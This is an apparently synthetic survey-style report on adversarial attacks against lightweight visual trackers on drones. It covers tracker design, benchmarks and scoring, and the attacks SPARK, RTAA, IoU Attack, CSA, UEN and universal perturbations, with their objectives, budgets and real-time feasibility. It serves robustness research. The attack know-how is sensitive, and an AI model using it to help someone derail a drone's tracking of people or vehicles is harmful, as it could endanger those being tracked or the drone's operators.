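# Adversarial attacks on lightweight visual trackers for drones, and the cost of defending them

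## How a drone tracks a target and what an attack changes

Visual object tracking means finding one chosen object in every frame of a video. A person or a detection program draws a box around the object in the first frame, and the tracker supplies the box in every later frame. On a drone (the papers write UAV, for unmanned aerial vehicle), the usual targets are people and vehicles, and the drone can use the box to aim its camera or steer its flight. *Siamese Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, lists traffic surveillance and security patrols among the uses.

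An adversarial attack on such a tracker deliberately changes the scene or the video frames so that the tracker puts its box in the wrong place. This report covers tracking from a camera on a drone, not the separate problem of tracking hostile drones from the ground.

### One cycle of tracking

The cycle starts when the software cuts out a square around the first box, resizes it to a fixed size and stores it as the template, the picture of the target that the tracker searches for later. In the next frame, the software cuts out a larger square, called the search region, around the target's last predicted position. The tracker looks only inside this region. *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used a template of 127 by 127 pixels and a search region of 255 by 255. Recent drone trackers mostly use 128 and 256.

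Next comes the comparison. A Siamese tracker passes the template $z$ and the search region $x$ through the same network $\varphi$, which turns each into a grid of features, and then computes

$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) \star \varphi(x) + b.$$

The star stands for cross-correlation, which slides the template's grid over the larger grid of the search region and records how well the two match at each position. The constant $b$ only shifts the scores.

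The tracker computes two maps from these matches. For every position, the classification map holds a score, which is high where the target seems to be and low on background, and the regression map holds the dimensions of a box. In SiamRPN, a 2018 tracker that Fu and colleagues describe, each position has $k$ preset boxes called anchors. The classification map needs $2k$ channels, for target and background at each anchor, and the regression map needs $4k$, for corrections to each anchor's center, width and height. Other trackers use no anchors and predict the distances from a point to the four sides of the box.

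The trackers of the last few years use a third arrangement, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Adaptive and View-Invariant Vision Transformer for Real-Time UAV Tracking*, write down compactly. The network outputs a score map $p$, a map of small position offsets $o$ and a map of box sizes $s$. The highest score gives a coarse position, and the other two maps refine it:

$$(x_c, y_c) = \arg\max p(x,y), \qquad (x_t, y_t) = (x_c, y_c) + o(x_c, y_c), \qquad (w, h) = s(x_c, y_c).$$

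Before taking the maximum, these trackers multiply the score map by a Hanning window, which falls smoothly from 1 at the center to 0 at the edges. The window reflects the assumption that targets rarely move far between frames. The new box then sets the position of the next search region, and the cycle repeats.

In flight the tracker has no true box to correct its prediction, so an error in one frame shifts the search region in the next. Suppose the search region is 160 pixels wide and the tracker puts its box 60 pixels to the right of a car that is 40 pixels wide. In the next frame the car is 60 pixels left of the center of the search region, where the window multiplies its score by about 0.15. The car's score drops from 0.9 to 0.13, and a patch of road near the center outscores it with only 0.2. If the car also moves another 25 pixels to the left, its center leaves the search region and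 no position in the map corresponds to it, but the tracker still returns a box because the map always has a maximum.

The window makes a sudden jump harder to cause, because the score of a false peak 60 pixels from the center is multiplied by the same factor of 0.15. It does very little to prevent drift. A false peak 10 pixels from the center keeps 96 percent of its score, and each such step moves the real target further toward the edge, where the window weakens its score more. An attacker can therefore cause six small errors in the same direction instead of one large one, and after that the tracker may not recover the target even on unaltered frames.

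Some trackers add checks. *T-SiamTPN* (Ardi, Jahanshahi and Diba, 2025) compares each new box with the previous one and restores the last stable box when the center has moved too far or the area has grown too much. It also keeps four newer templates beside the original and refreshes them only when the tracker's confidence is high. Both measures target ordinary tracking errors. A slow drift can stay below the movement threshold, and a tracker that assigns high confidence to a wrong box will store background as a template.

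### Trackers in the order they arrived

Correlation filters were long the standard choice for drones. A correlation filter is a small array of numbers that responds strongly where it lies over the target. The tracker refits the filter as the video runs, using hand-designed features, and compares it with each position in the image. In the Fourier domain this comparison becomes a simple multiplication, so an ordinary CPU is fast enough. Wu and colleagues report 622.5 frames per second for KCF, a well-known filter, on a desktop machine with an Intel i9 processor. The filters were less accurate than their own tracker, which put its box within 20 pixels of the target's center in 84.1 percent of frames, averaged over five drone benchmarks. KCF did so in 53.1 percent. RACF, the most accurate filter in the comparison, reached 74.6 percent but ran at only 35.6 frames per second.

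Siamese trackers, which became popular with SiamFC in 2016, learn before the flight instead of during it. Engineers train the network once on large video collections and then keep its weights fixed. The network needs to process the template only in the first frame, so each later frame requires one pass for the search region and one comparison.

SiamRPN++ is the heavier reference point among them. Earlier Siamese trackers used shallow networks because deeper ones performed worse. Li and colleagues traced the problem to padding, the border of zeros that deep networks add to their feature grids. Because the target was always centered in the training images, a padded network learned to predict the center regardless of the image. Shifting the targets at random by up to 64 pixels during training removed most of that bias and made it possible to use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. To keep the tracker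 light, they compared the template and search region channel by channel, using a layer with a tenth of the parameters of SiamRPN's. The tracker ran at 35 frames per second on a Titan Xp, a desktop graphics card that few drones could carry, and variants with smaller networks ran at over 70.

The Siamese trackers made for drones went back to small networks. SiamAPN (2021) uses AlexNet, a shallow network from 2012, and replaces the many preset anchors with a few it proposes for each image. SiamAPN++ keeps that scheme and adds attention, an operation that lets distant parts of an image influence one another's features. HiFT, also from 2021, takes features from the last three layers of its convolutional network and merges them with a small transformer, a network built mainly from attention. All three are lightweight trackers, designed to run in real time on the drone's own processor.

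The newest group of trackers drops the separate comparison step. A vision transformer cuts the template and search region into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes all the tokens together through a stack of similar layers. Information passes between the template and the search region inside each layer. This is accurate but takes a lot of computation, so researchers have reduced the number of layers that run. A layer-skipping tracker, which the papers call an adaptive tracker, selects which layers to run for each input.

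AVTrack, a tracker by Wu and colleagues, has a gate at every layer after the first few. The gate computes a probability from a small slice of the current features. If the probability is above a threshold, the layer runs; otherwise, the features skip to the next layer. The first layers always run, because a network that skipped every layer would never compare the template with the search region. A training penalty keeps the average probability low, because otherwise the network would learn to run every layer. AVTrack needs between 0.97 and 2.4 billion arithmetic operations, depending on the frame.

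Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity-Guided Layer-Adaptive Vision Transformer for UAV Tracking*, considered a gate at every layer wasteful. Their measurements showed that the deep layers change the features little. Their tracker, SGLATrack, always runs the first six of its twelve layers, and a small selection network then picks only one of the remaining six to run. On the benchmark UAV123, this raised the speed from 175.5 to 224.7 frames per second and lowered the success score, an overlap measure defined below, from 67.1 to 66.9 percent. The choice of layer matters somewhat, since always using the seventh gave a success score of 65.4 percent.

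LGTrack, by Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Guided UAV Tracking*, uses the same selection but fixes eight layers and picks one of the last four. It uses part of the saved time for an extra attention module, and its training hides parts of the template so that the tracker copes better when something blocks the view. OCTrack, from Zhang, Yu and Lin, in *Rethinking Occlusion Modeling for UAV Tracking*, adds a bias toward early layers. In their tests, the selection settled on a single depth for each strength of that bias, so an "adaptive" tracker can in practice have a fixed depth. *EnTeR-Track* (2026) removes tokens instead of layers, discarding uninformative patches, and reaches 257 frames per second on a GPU and 119 on a CPU.

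A tracker's speed depends on the hardware it runs on. The three Jetson boards in the table are NVIDIA's small computers for robots and drones, and the other entries are desktop graphics cards.

| Hardware | Frames per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | SiamAPN 6.7, SiamAPN++ 7, HiFT 7.3 | Ardi and colleagues |
| Jetson TX2 | SGLATrack 33 | Xue and colleagues |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | SiamAPN 35.2, HiFT 35.6, AVTrack 42.3 | Wu and colleagues |
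| Titan Xp | SiamRPN++ 35 | Li and colleagues |
| Titan X | HiFT 160.3, SiamAPN 194.4, AVTrack 256.8 | Wu and colleagues |
| Titan X | LGTrack 258.7, AVTrack 260.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| RTX 2080 Ti | HiFT 122.6, AVTrack 197.3, SGLATrack 224.7 | Xue and colleagues |
| RTX 4060 Ti | AVTrack 210.5, SGLATrack 243.9, OCTrack 265.2 | Zhang and colleagues |

Only figures in the same row can be ranked against each other. AVTrack runs fastest on the Titan X, the oldest of the three cards used to time it in these papers, so speed must also depend on the rest of the machine and the software.

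Trackers run much slower on a drone than on a desktop, and the slowdown varies by tracker. AVTrack is 60 percent faster than HiFT on the Titan X but only 19 percent faster on the Xavier, although it needs at most a third of HiFT's arithmetic operations. Operation counts are therefore a poor predictor of onboard speed. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, and AVTrack takes nearly 24 on the Xavier, leaving little margin. SGLATrack reached its 33 frames per second on the weaker TX2 without special acceleration software, which is probably the most encouraging onboard result in the table.

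### Benchmarks and scores

Researchers repeatedly use six public collections of drone video to compare trackers and attacks on trackers. People have marked the true box around the target in each frame.

| Benchmark | Sequences | Frame rate, targets and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UAV123 | 123 | 30 frames per second; people, cars, boats and other objects; 8 sequences come from a simulator |
| UAV123@10fps | 123 | The UAV123 sequences at 10 frames per second |
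| UAVDT | 50 | Vehicles, in varied weather and from varied heights |
| DTB70 | 70 | Objects of many sizes, with strong drone motion |
| VisDrone | 35 in the 2018 test set | People and vehicles, often in crowded scenes |
| UAVTrack112 | 112 | Varied objects filmed on real flights, with fast motion and low resolution |

The two versions of UAV123 show how a target's movement between frames affects tracking. In the version at 10 frames per second, the target moves about three times as far between frames as in the other, so it lies further from the center of the search region. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the lower frame rate reduced HiFT's precision from 78.7 to 74.9 percent and AVTrack's from 84.8 to 83.2 percent.

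Rankings from small datasets are also noisy. On UAVDT, SGLATrack clearly beat several trackers on one measure but lost to some of them on the other, and Xue and colleagues suspect that UAVDT's 50 sequences are too few. A difference of a point or two on UAVDT, whether between trackers or attacks, deserves little weight.

Two measures appear in nearly every paper. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted center lies within a set distance of the true center, normally 20 pixels. It ignores the size of the box. The success score takes size into account through IoU, intersection over union: the shared area of the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and two separate boxes an IoU of 0. For every threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, let $S(\tau)$ be the share of frames whose IoU reaches $\tau$. The success score is the area under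 that curve,

$$\int_0^1 S(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

which equals the average IoU over all frames. Papers often label it AUC, for area under the curve, or success rate.

Precision and IoU can respond differently to the same error. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The frame counts as a full hit for precision. The boxes share 8,000 square pixels of a combined 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The same 20-pixel shift would lower the IoU far more for a smaller target. If an attack kept the predicted box's center in place but halved its width and height, precision would not change, while the IoU would fall to 0.25. Reporting only one of the two measures may therefore hide an attack's effect.

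In the usual protocol, the tracker receives the true box in the first frame and then runs to the end of the sequence without correction. UAV123 sequences average 915 frames. On a sequence of that length, a tracker that permanently loses its target at frame 100 gets at most 11 percent precision. An attack can therefore cause a large drop by disrupting a few critical frames, and a benchmark average does not show whether the attack had to act on ten frames or on all of them.

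### What an attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to an image $x$ so that the network's output goes wrong on $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel:

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } i.$$

Digital images store red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, an attack can change each number by at most 8, and a person watching the video would usually notice little or nothing.

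Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. Let $L$ measure how wrong the tracker's output is, for example by comparing the score at the true position with the highest score elsewhere. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attacker raises the error $L$ most by changing every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases $L$. The error then grows by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A search region of 256 by 256 pixels with three color channels has 196,608 values, and the changes to all of them add to the error. Random noise of equal strength does much less harm because its effects mostly cancel. The approximation holds only near the original image, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the derivatives after each one.

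The choice of $L$ determines which part of the cycle fails. An attacker can suppress the target's peak in the classification map, raise a false peak beside it, or distort the regression map so that the box grows or shrinks. Changing the template affects every later comparison, because the tracker keeps using it. Changing the search region requires new computation for each frame, which on live video must finish before the next frame arrives. A universal perturbation avoids that limit because the attacker computes a single pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. In layer-skipping trackers, the attacker can also target the gate, because it uses features of an image that the attacker controls.

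How well an attacker can choose $\delta$ depends on their access to the tracker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the tracker, including its weights, and can compute the derivatives exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights but may still be able to submit images and observe the boxes the tracker returns. An attacker who has no contact with the tracker usually computes the perturbation on another tracker, often one with public code, and applies it to the target. Transfer is the effect that an attack or defense built for one tracker has on another. It matters a great deal for drones because a drone's owner has no reason to publish which tracker it runs. White-box results still show how badly a tracker can fail, even if few attackers could cause that failure.

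All of this assumes that the attacker can edit digital frames between the camera and the tracker, for instance through compromised software on the drone or, when the tracker runs on the ground, by tampering with the video link. An attacker without that access has to change the scene instead, with a printed pattern on a car roof or clothing, or with a screen or a light. A per-pixel budget then no longer applies, so the pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. But it covers only part of the picture, the attacker doesn't choose the distances and angles at which the camera records it, and it looks slightly different in every frame.

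## Why small targets and moving cameras matter

Drones film from a height, so many of their targets cover few pixels. *WebUAV-3M* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 4,500 aerial videos, measures target size as the square root of the box's area. The average is about 50 pixels, and the smallest targets are around 10. The camera also moves with the drone, which shifts everything in the picture at once. Both conditions leave the tracker less room for error, so a smaller adversarial perturbation might be enough to make it fail.

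### The same error on a small and a large target

Take a square target with sides of $s$ pixels, and a predicted box of the same size that lies $d$ pixels too far to one side. As long as the boxes still touch,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{s-d}{s+d}.$$

| Sideways error | IoU, 16-pixel target | IoU, 100-pixel target | Within the 20-pixel threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.33 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 16 pixels | 0 | 0.72 | Yes |
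| 20 pixels | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |

On the small target, a box that misses completely can still count as precise. If two people walk side by side, 18 pixels apart, and an attack makes the tracker switch from one to the other, precision stays at 100 percent even though the drone now follows the wrong person.

The success score would reflect that failure, but some of the low overlap it records on small targets comes from labeling error. People draw or correct the true boxes by hand, and a 2-pixel slip lowers the IoU of a perfect prediction to 0.78 on the 16-pixel target, against 0.96 on the large one. Judging an attack on drone video therefore requires both measures.

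In their review of Siamese trackers, Fu and colleagues also report normalized precision, which divides the horizontal error by the target's width and the vertical error by its height. The 8-pixel error becomes 0.5 on the small target and 0.08 on the large one. Their score is the area under the curve for thresholds up to 0.5, so a box that is off by half the target's width scores zero. This is probably a better measure for attacks on small targets than the fixed 20-pixel threshold.

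### How little movement a small target allows

The search region shrinks with the target. Siamese trackers usually add a margin of context, $c = (w+h)/2$, to the width $w$ and the height $h$ of the last box, and cut out a template with sides of

$$\sqrt{(w+c)(h+c)}.$$

The search region is wider than the template by the ratio of the two input sizes, 255 to 127. For a 16 by 16 target, $c$ is 16, the template covers 32 by 32 camera pixels, and the search region is 32 × 255/127, or about 64 pixels wide. The software then enlarges the region roughly fourfold to 255 pixels, which adds no detail. A 100 by 100 target gets a region about 402 pixels wide, which the software shrinks to 255. Both targets fill about a quarter of their region's width, so they are the same size when they reach the network, but the smaller one is blurry because it was enlarged.

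The center of the small target leaves the region once it is just over 32 pixels from the last predicted position. That distance combines the error in the last box with the movement between frames. Suppose an attack has pushed the box 20 pixels to the left of the target, which still counts as precise. If the drone then turns so that the picture shifts 13 pixels to the right, the target's center is 33 pixels away and outside the region. For the 100-pixel target, 33 pixels is only a sixth of the available 201.

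In trackers with a Hanning window, a displacement of 24 pixels cuts the small target's score to 15 percent, even though the target is still inside the search region.

For a camera fixed to the drone, with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and an 80-degree field of view, one degree near the center corresponds to about 13 pixels. If the last box was accurate, the tracker loses a stationary 16-pixel target when the camera turns 2.4 degrees between two frames, which is 72 degrees per second at 30 frames per second. If the box was already 20 pixels off in the direction that adds to this shift, 27 degrees per second is enough. At 10 frames per second, the two figures fall to 24 and 9 degrees per second. A tracker too slow to process every frame also loses the target at lower turning speeds. A gimbal that steadies the camera lets the drone turn somewhat faster before this happens.

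When the camera rolls around its viewing axis, an object at the center of the picture stays in place, and objects farther from the center move more. A roll of 6 degrees shifts an object by about 32 pixels if it is 310 pixels from the center.

### Small size and motion without an attacker

Trackers have trouble with small targets even on clean video. For their review, Fu and colleagues ran Siamese trackers on a Jetson AGX Xavier over six aerial benchmarks and sorted the sequences by difficulty. In the table, "viewpoint change" includes camera motion. SiamRPN++ is the fast version with AlexNet, and all scores are percentages.

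| Tracker and measure | All sequences | Low resolution | Viewpoint change | Fast motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamAPN, precision | 77.3 | 69.7 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| SiamAPN, success | 57.8 | 46.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| SiamAPN++, precision | 76.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| SiamAPN++, success | 57.4 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 54.5 |
| SiamRPN++, precision | 77.1 | 69.2 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| SiamRPN++, success | 57.1 | 46.1 | 55.0 | 53.3 |

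At low resolution, all three trackers lose about a tenth of their precision and nearly a fifth of their success score. The larger drop in success fits the box calculation above. Camera motion seems to do much less harm, with no loss above 4 points, but the labels apply to whole sequences, so a long video with one abrupt turn counts entirely as camera motion. A sequence can also carry several labels.

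Measurements for single frames show a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues built separate test sets of 100 videos for different difficulties and ran 43 trackers on them. Accuracy changed little for targets larger than 150 pixels and dropped rapidly below 30 pixels. They scored camera motion from 0 to 1. The score is 0 unless the camera moves abruptly, in which case it grows with the target's shift relative to its size. Every tracker became significantly less accurate as the score rose. This suggests that the losses in the table are small because they are averaged over mostly calm frames.

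The most direct work on shaking cameras is on a related task, tracking many objects at once while keeping each one's identity. In *JitTrack*, Shan and Zhang (2026) plotted camera shake in VisDrone footage against identity switches, in which a tracker confuses one object with another. The switches often happened during strong shake, but the paper does not give scores by level of shake, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

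Their remedy does give some evidence about the cause. During training, they displaced the true boxes as a drone's yaw, pitch and roll would, with rolls of up to 6 degrees, and the network learned to restore them. This raised recall, the share of objects found, from 28.5 to 41.4 percent, while ordinary random displacements raised it only to 36.0 percent. In the full system, another module estimates one common shift for all objects and corrects their expected positions before matching.

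Shan and Zhang then flew the system on a quadrotor with a Jetson Orin NX and a lidar. The drone had to follow one person while a second person repeatedly walked across the line of sight. The baseline tracker failed in all ten trials, and JitTrack succeeded in nine. The trials combined camera shake with occlusion, so they don't show how many of the failures came from the shake. The result also doesn't carry over directly to a tracker that follows one target. JitTrack looks for objects in the whole picture, where a sudden turn makes it harder to tell them apart, while a Siamese tracker that looks only inside a 64-pixel square can lose its target altogether.

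### Random noise and blur

Random noise is a useful baseline for adversarial attacks, because the attacker's calculations would be pointless if random changes of equal strength did as much harm. In *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight Trackers Under Correlated and Uncorrelated Noise*, Naumenko, Naumenko and colleagues (2026) tested six trackers small enough for a Raspberry Pi 4 or 5. The trackers were ECO, a correlation filter; the Siamese trackers DaSiamRPN, NanoTrack v2 and NanoTrack v3; and the transformers ViTTrack and HiT. The tests used GOT-10k, a collection of general rather than aerial video. They ran on a Xeon server, so they measure accuracy but not speed on the small boards.

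The team added two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise changed every pixel value by a random amount, with a variance of 25 to 625. Salt-and-pepper noise turned a random 10 to 50 percent of the pixels black or white. Each kind came in four versions, because the pattern could change every frame or stay fixed, and the three color channels could share one pattern or have separate ones.

Gaussian noise caused negligible loss up to a moderate variance, and even at the highest level the trackers kept much of their success score. The standard deviation at that level is 25, so about three quarters of pixel values change by more than 8, the example perturbation budget from the previous section. Salt-and-pepper noise was far worse, and ECO and DaSiamRPN fell to a small fraction of their clean scores at medium densities. The ranking on clean video did not predict the ranking on degraded video. HiT and NanoTrack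 v3 were among the best trackers on clean video but declined faster than NanoTrack v2, which overtook them in nearly all settings once the noise grew stronger. ViTTrack stayed ahead of NanoTrack v2 throughout.

A fixed Gaussian pattern usually hurt the trackers slightly less than a new one in every frame, and Naumenko and colleagues suggest that the trackers treat the fixed pattern as a stable part of the target's appearance. This may not hold for a universal perturbation, because an attacker computes it to mislead the tracker.

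*Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 trackers on aerial video from UAV123@10fps and DTB70, using 18 kinds of degradation, most of them at three strengths. The "adversarial" corruptions listed in its abstract are fog, rain, snow, frost and spatter, and involve no attacker. The table shows the average loss relative to clean video.

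| Degradation | Loss of success score | Loss of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Motion blur | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| Rain, defocus and Gaussian noise together | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| Zoom blur | 68.0% | 72.9% |

Impulse noise is no worse than Gaussian noise here, although it was worse in the Raspberry Pi comparison. The two studies used different noise strengths, so neither shows which kind is worse in general. Motion blur, the degradation most typical of a fast-turning drone, reduces success scores by twice as much as precision scores. The trackers often still find roughly the right place but draw an inaccurate bounding box.

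The trackers also differed in ways the averages don't show. Gaussian noise lowered the success score of SiamAPN++ from 57.9 to 41.1 percent, that of HiFT from 57.3 to 46.1 percent, and that of SiamRPN++, the heavier reference tracker, from 60.4 to 49.5 percent. Across all degradations, SiamAPN++ lost 28.9 percent of its success score, HiFT 23.4 percent, and SiamRPN++ 19.1 percent. Making networks small enough to run fast may also make them less robust, though HiFT lost less than SiamAPN++.

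### Attack strength by target size and camera motion

No known study isolates the effect of target size or camera motion on a tracker under attack. *Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack designed for drone trackers, reports results for seven Siamese trackers on UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112, but as averages over all sequences. One hint of such an effect is that the success score fell by a larger percentage than precision for all seven trackers. For SiamAPN++, precision dropped from 76.5 to 47.2 percent and success from 57.2 to 21.9 percent.

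Those two numbers limit the average IoU in the frames that still count as precise. Even if those frames accounted for all the remaining overlap, their average IoU would be 21.9/47.2, or 0.46. Before the attack, the same ceiling was 0.75. So many of the frames that count as precise must have poor boxes. Slightly displaced boxes on small targets would produce this pattern, but so would boxes of the wrong size, and the attack's training objective includes a term for shrinking the box. The averages can't separate these two causes, which is one reason to want results by target size. Another is that the attack adjusts its downsampling to the size of the target.

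*WebUAV-3M* comes closest to having the necessary data. One of its test sets contains 100 videos with adversarial changes of increasing strength, and another contains 100 videos chosen for their range of target sizes, but Zhang and colleagues do not vary attack strength and target size together.

Tracking may be more fragile for small targets because, as described above, a few pixels of drift take a small target out of its box, and a few more take it out of the search region. But an attacker who edits the camera's frame also has fewer pixels to change, about 4,100 in the search region of a 16-pixel target against some 160,000 for a 100-pixel target. Enlarging the small region spreads each altered pixel over about 16 pixels of the network's input, so the attacker can't set those independently. Ad2Attack changes the cropped search region instead, where the attacker controls all 65,025 pixels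 whatever the target's size. Experiments of that kind may overstate how easily an attacker who edits the frame could disturb the tracking of a small target.

It is therefore plausible that small targets are more fragile under attack, but this has not been measured. Small targets score lower even without an attack, so a test would have to measure how far each sequence's score falls from its clean version, then compare those losses between size groups at the same perturbation budget. The effect of motion could be tested mostly with existing material, by running one attack on both versions of UAV123 to see whether larger movement between frames makes the attack more effective.

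## Attacks carried over from general tracking

Researchers developed the standard attacks on trackers between 2019 and 2021, mostly against general-purpose trackers such as SiamRPN++. Some optimize a new perturbation for every frame, while others use a network trained in advance to produce one in a single pass. Both kinds can target the tracker's output or the features in its intermediate layers. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 reran several of these attacks on aerial video, including against trackers built for drones, so they are a better guide than the original papers to what an attacker could do to a drone.

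### Optimizing each frame

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single full-budget step described earlier, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps instead. Both come from image classification, where an error is a wrong label, so an attacker who applies them to a tracker first has to define what counts as an error.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SPARK*, proposed a definition that fits any tracker that scores candidate boxes. Let $b^*$ be the box that the tracker selects on the unaltered frame, $y^*$ the score of that box on the altered frame, and $y^i$ the score of another candidate $b^i$. The attack lowers

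$$f = y^* - \max_{\mathrm{IoU}(b^i,\,b^*)=0} y^i.$$

Once $f$ is negative, a box that doesn't touch the target has the highest score, and the tracker's output jumps there. A targeted version considers only boxes centered on a position the attacker chooses, so the attacker can steer the output along a chosen path. Neither version needs the ground-truth box.

SPARK, the attack built on this objective, saves time by reusing the perturbations from earlier frames and computing only a small addition for each new frame, which works because consecutive frames are similar. Guo and colleagues tried to steer a Siamese tracker that had an AlexNet backbone on OTB100, a set of 100 general videos. FGSM succeeded in only 8 percent of frames. BIM succeeded in 69.6 percent, with ten iterations and 326 milliseconds per frame. SPARK succeeded in 78.9 percent, with 2.25 iterations and 62 milliseconds, and changed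 pixel values by an average of 1.04, compared with 5.88 for BIM. SPARK's 62 milliseconds is still nearly twice the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

An attacker who cannot compute perturbations as fast as the camera delivers frames can reuse old ones. In one test, BIM computed a perturbation at every tenth frame, applied it to the frames in between as well, and succeeded in 53.7 percent of frames. The paper lists an average of 4.6 iterations per frame for this test, but ten iterations at every tenth frame should average one per frame, so it is uncertain how much computation the reuse saves.

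RTAA, which dates from 2020, attacks the classification map and the regression map together. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, describe an extended version. RTAA evaluates a classification loss $L_c$ and a box loss $L_r$ with two sets of labels. The "correct" labels $p$ come from the tracker's previous box. The false labels $p^*$ swap target and background and shift and rescale the box at random. Over $N$ candidate regions $I_n$, the objective is

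$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[L_c(I_n,p_c) - L_c(I_n,p_c^*)\big] + \lambda\big[L_r(I_n,p_r) - L_r(I_n,p_r^*)\big].$$

Each of $M$ steps changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon/M$ in the direction that increases $L_{\text{adv}}$, which moves the output away from the correct labels and toward the false ones. (The paper describes this as minimizing $L_{\text{adv}}$, but its update formula increases it.) The perturbation from one frame is the starting point for the next. In the paper's tests, distorting the boxes did more damage than distorting the scores, and distorting both did the most.

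The table shows success scores on UAV123, in percent, with a budget of 10. None of the five trackers was built for drones. The last column shows the scores when a perturbation generated using SiamRPN++ was applied to a different tracker.

| Tracker | Clean | Random noise of similar strength | RTAA | Perturbation from SiamRPN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 60.6 | 59.6 | 4.3 | – |
| SiamCAR | 62.1 | 60.5 | 5.2 | 22.7 |
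| RT-MDNet | 51.2 | 49.1 | 7.9 | 46.8 |
| DiMP | 64.6 | 63.6 | 5.1 | 52.8 |
| TransT | 67.9 | 63.3 | 17.0 | 55.1 |

Random noise lowers tracking scores by only 1 to 5 points, so nearly all of RTAA's effect comes from the optimization. The attack also slowed SiamRPN++ from 75.8 to 1.7 frames per second on an RTX 2080 Ti desktop card.

SPARK and RTAA both need derivatives, and therefore the weights of some tracker. Jia, Song and colleagues, in *IoU Attack*, used only the boxes that the tracker returns. For each frame, the attack compares the box $b'$ on an altered image with the tracker's boxes on the clean current and previous frames:

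$$S = \lambda\,\mathrm{IoU}(b', b_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{IoU}(b', b_{t-1}).$$

The attack tries several random changes of equal strength, keeps the one with the lowest $S$, takes a small step toward a very noisy image and repeats. This lowered SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 from 69.5 to 49.9 percent, while random noise of the same strength lowered it to 63.1.

The attack needed about 21 queries per frame for SiamRPN++ and 54 for LTMU, a tracker for long videos. At the 35 frames per second that Li and colleagues reported for SiamRPN++, 21 queries take 0.6 seconds. The tracker also has to process the same frame repeatedly before moving on, which a drone in flight wouldn't do, so in practice the attacker would need a working copy of the tracker. Jia, Song and colleagues didn't test the attack on an aerial benchmark, and the later comparisons on aerial video don't include it.

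### Computing the attack in advance

An attacker can do the heavy computation beforehand by training a second network, called a generator, to turn a search region into a perturbation. Yan, Wang and colleagues trained one against SiamRPN++ in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (2020), using frames from GOT-10k. They kept SiamRPN++'s weights fixed during training.

The loss of the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, or CSA, applies only where the tracker sees a likely target on the clean image. With $f_+$ and $f_-$ as the target and background scores at those positions, and $R_w$ and $R_h$ as the outputs for the box's width and height, its two main terms are

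$$L_C = \tfrac{1}{N}\max(f_+ - f_-,\,-5), \qquad L_S = \tfrac{1}{N}\big[\max(R_w,-5) + \max(R_h,-5)\big].$$

Lowering $L_C$ "cools" the peak in the score map, and lowering $L_S$ shrinks the box. The limit of −5 stops the generator from pushing these values down indefinitely, which would require stronger noise. A third term penalizes the overall size of the perturbation, but the original CSA has no fixed perturbation budget.

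UEN, a 2021 generator by Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking*, limits each change to 16 and pushes the tracker's box as far away as possible. Its loss is

$$L = y_p + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(y_{\text{gt}}^{m} - y_{\text{far}}^{m}\big),$$

where $y_p$ is the score of the box that the tracker would have selected, $y_{\text{gt}}$ are scores at the target's position, and $y_{\text{far}}$ are scores at the most distant one, usually a corner of the search region. $M$ is 5. Plain IoU can't identify the most distant box, because it is zero for every box that misses the target. Chen, Fu and colleagues therefore use GIoU, a variant that keeps falling toward −1 as two separate boxes move apart.

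UEN took 2.25 milliseconds per frame on an NVIDIA P40 graphics card, whichever Siamese tracker it attacked. BIM took 99 milliseconds against the smallest of those trackers and 1,249 against the largest, because it computes derivatives through the whole network. A generator doesn't need the tracker's weights after training, but its perturbations are still tailored to the tracker it trained against.

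A universal perturbation takes even less computation. Guo and colleagues expected such perturbations to often fail against trackers, because each video has a different template. Jia, Song and colleagues tried one designed for image classifiers, and it lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 by only 2.7 points.

Jia, Ma and colleagues got much stronger results by computing the pattern with RTAA's loss on about 32,400 video frames. The pattern lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ on UAV123 from 60.6 to 40.9 percent, and the tracker still ran at 74.7 frames per second. However, the pattern takes longer to work than RTAA's per-frame perturbations. SiamRPN++ lost its target completely, meaning five frames in a row without any overlap, after an average of 507 frames with the pattern and 87 with RTAA. At 30 frames per second, that is about 17 seconds compared with 3.

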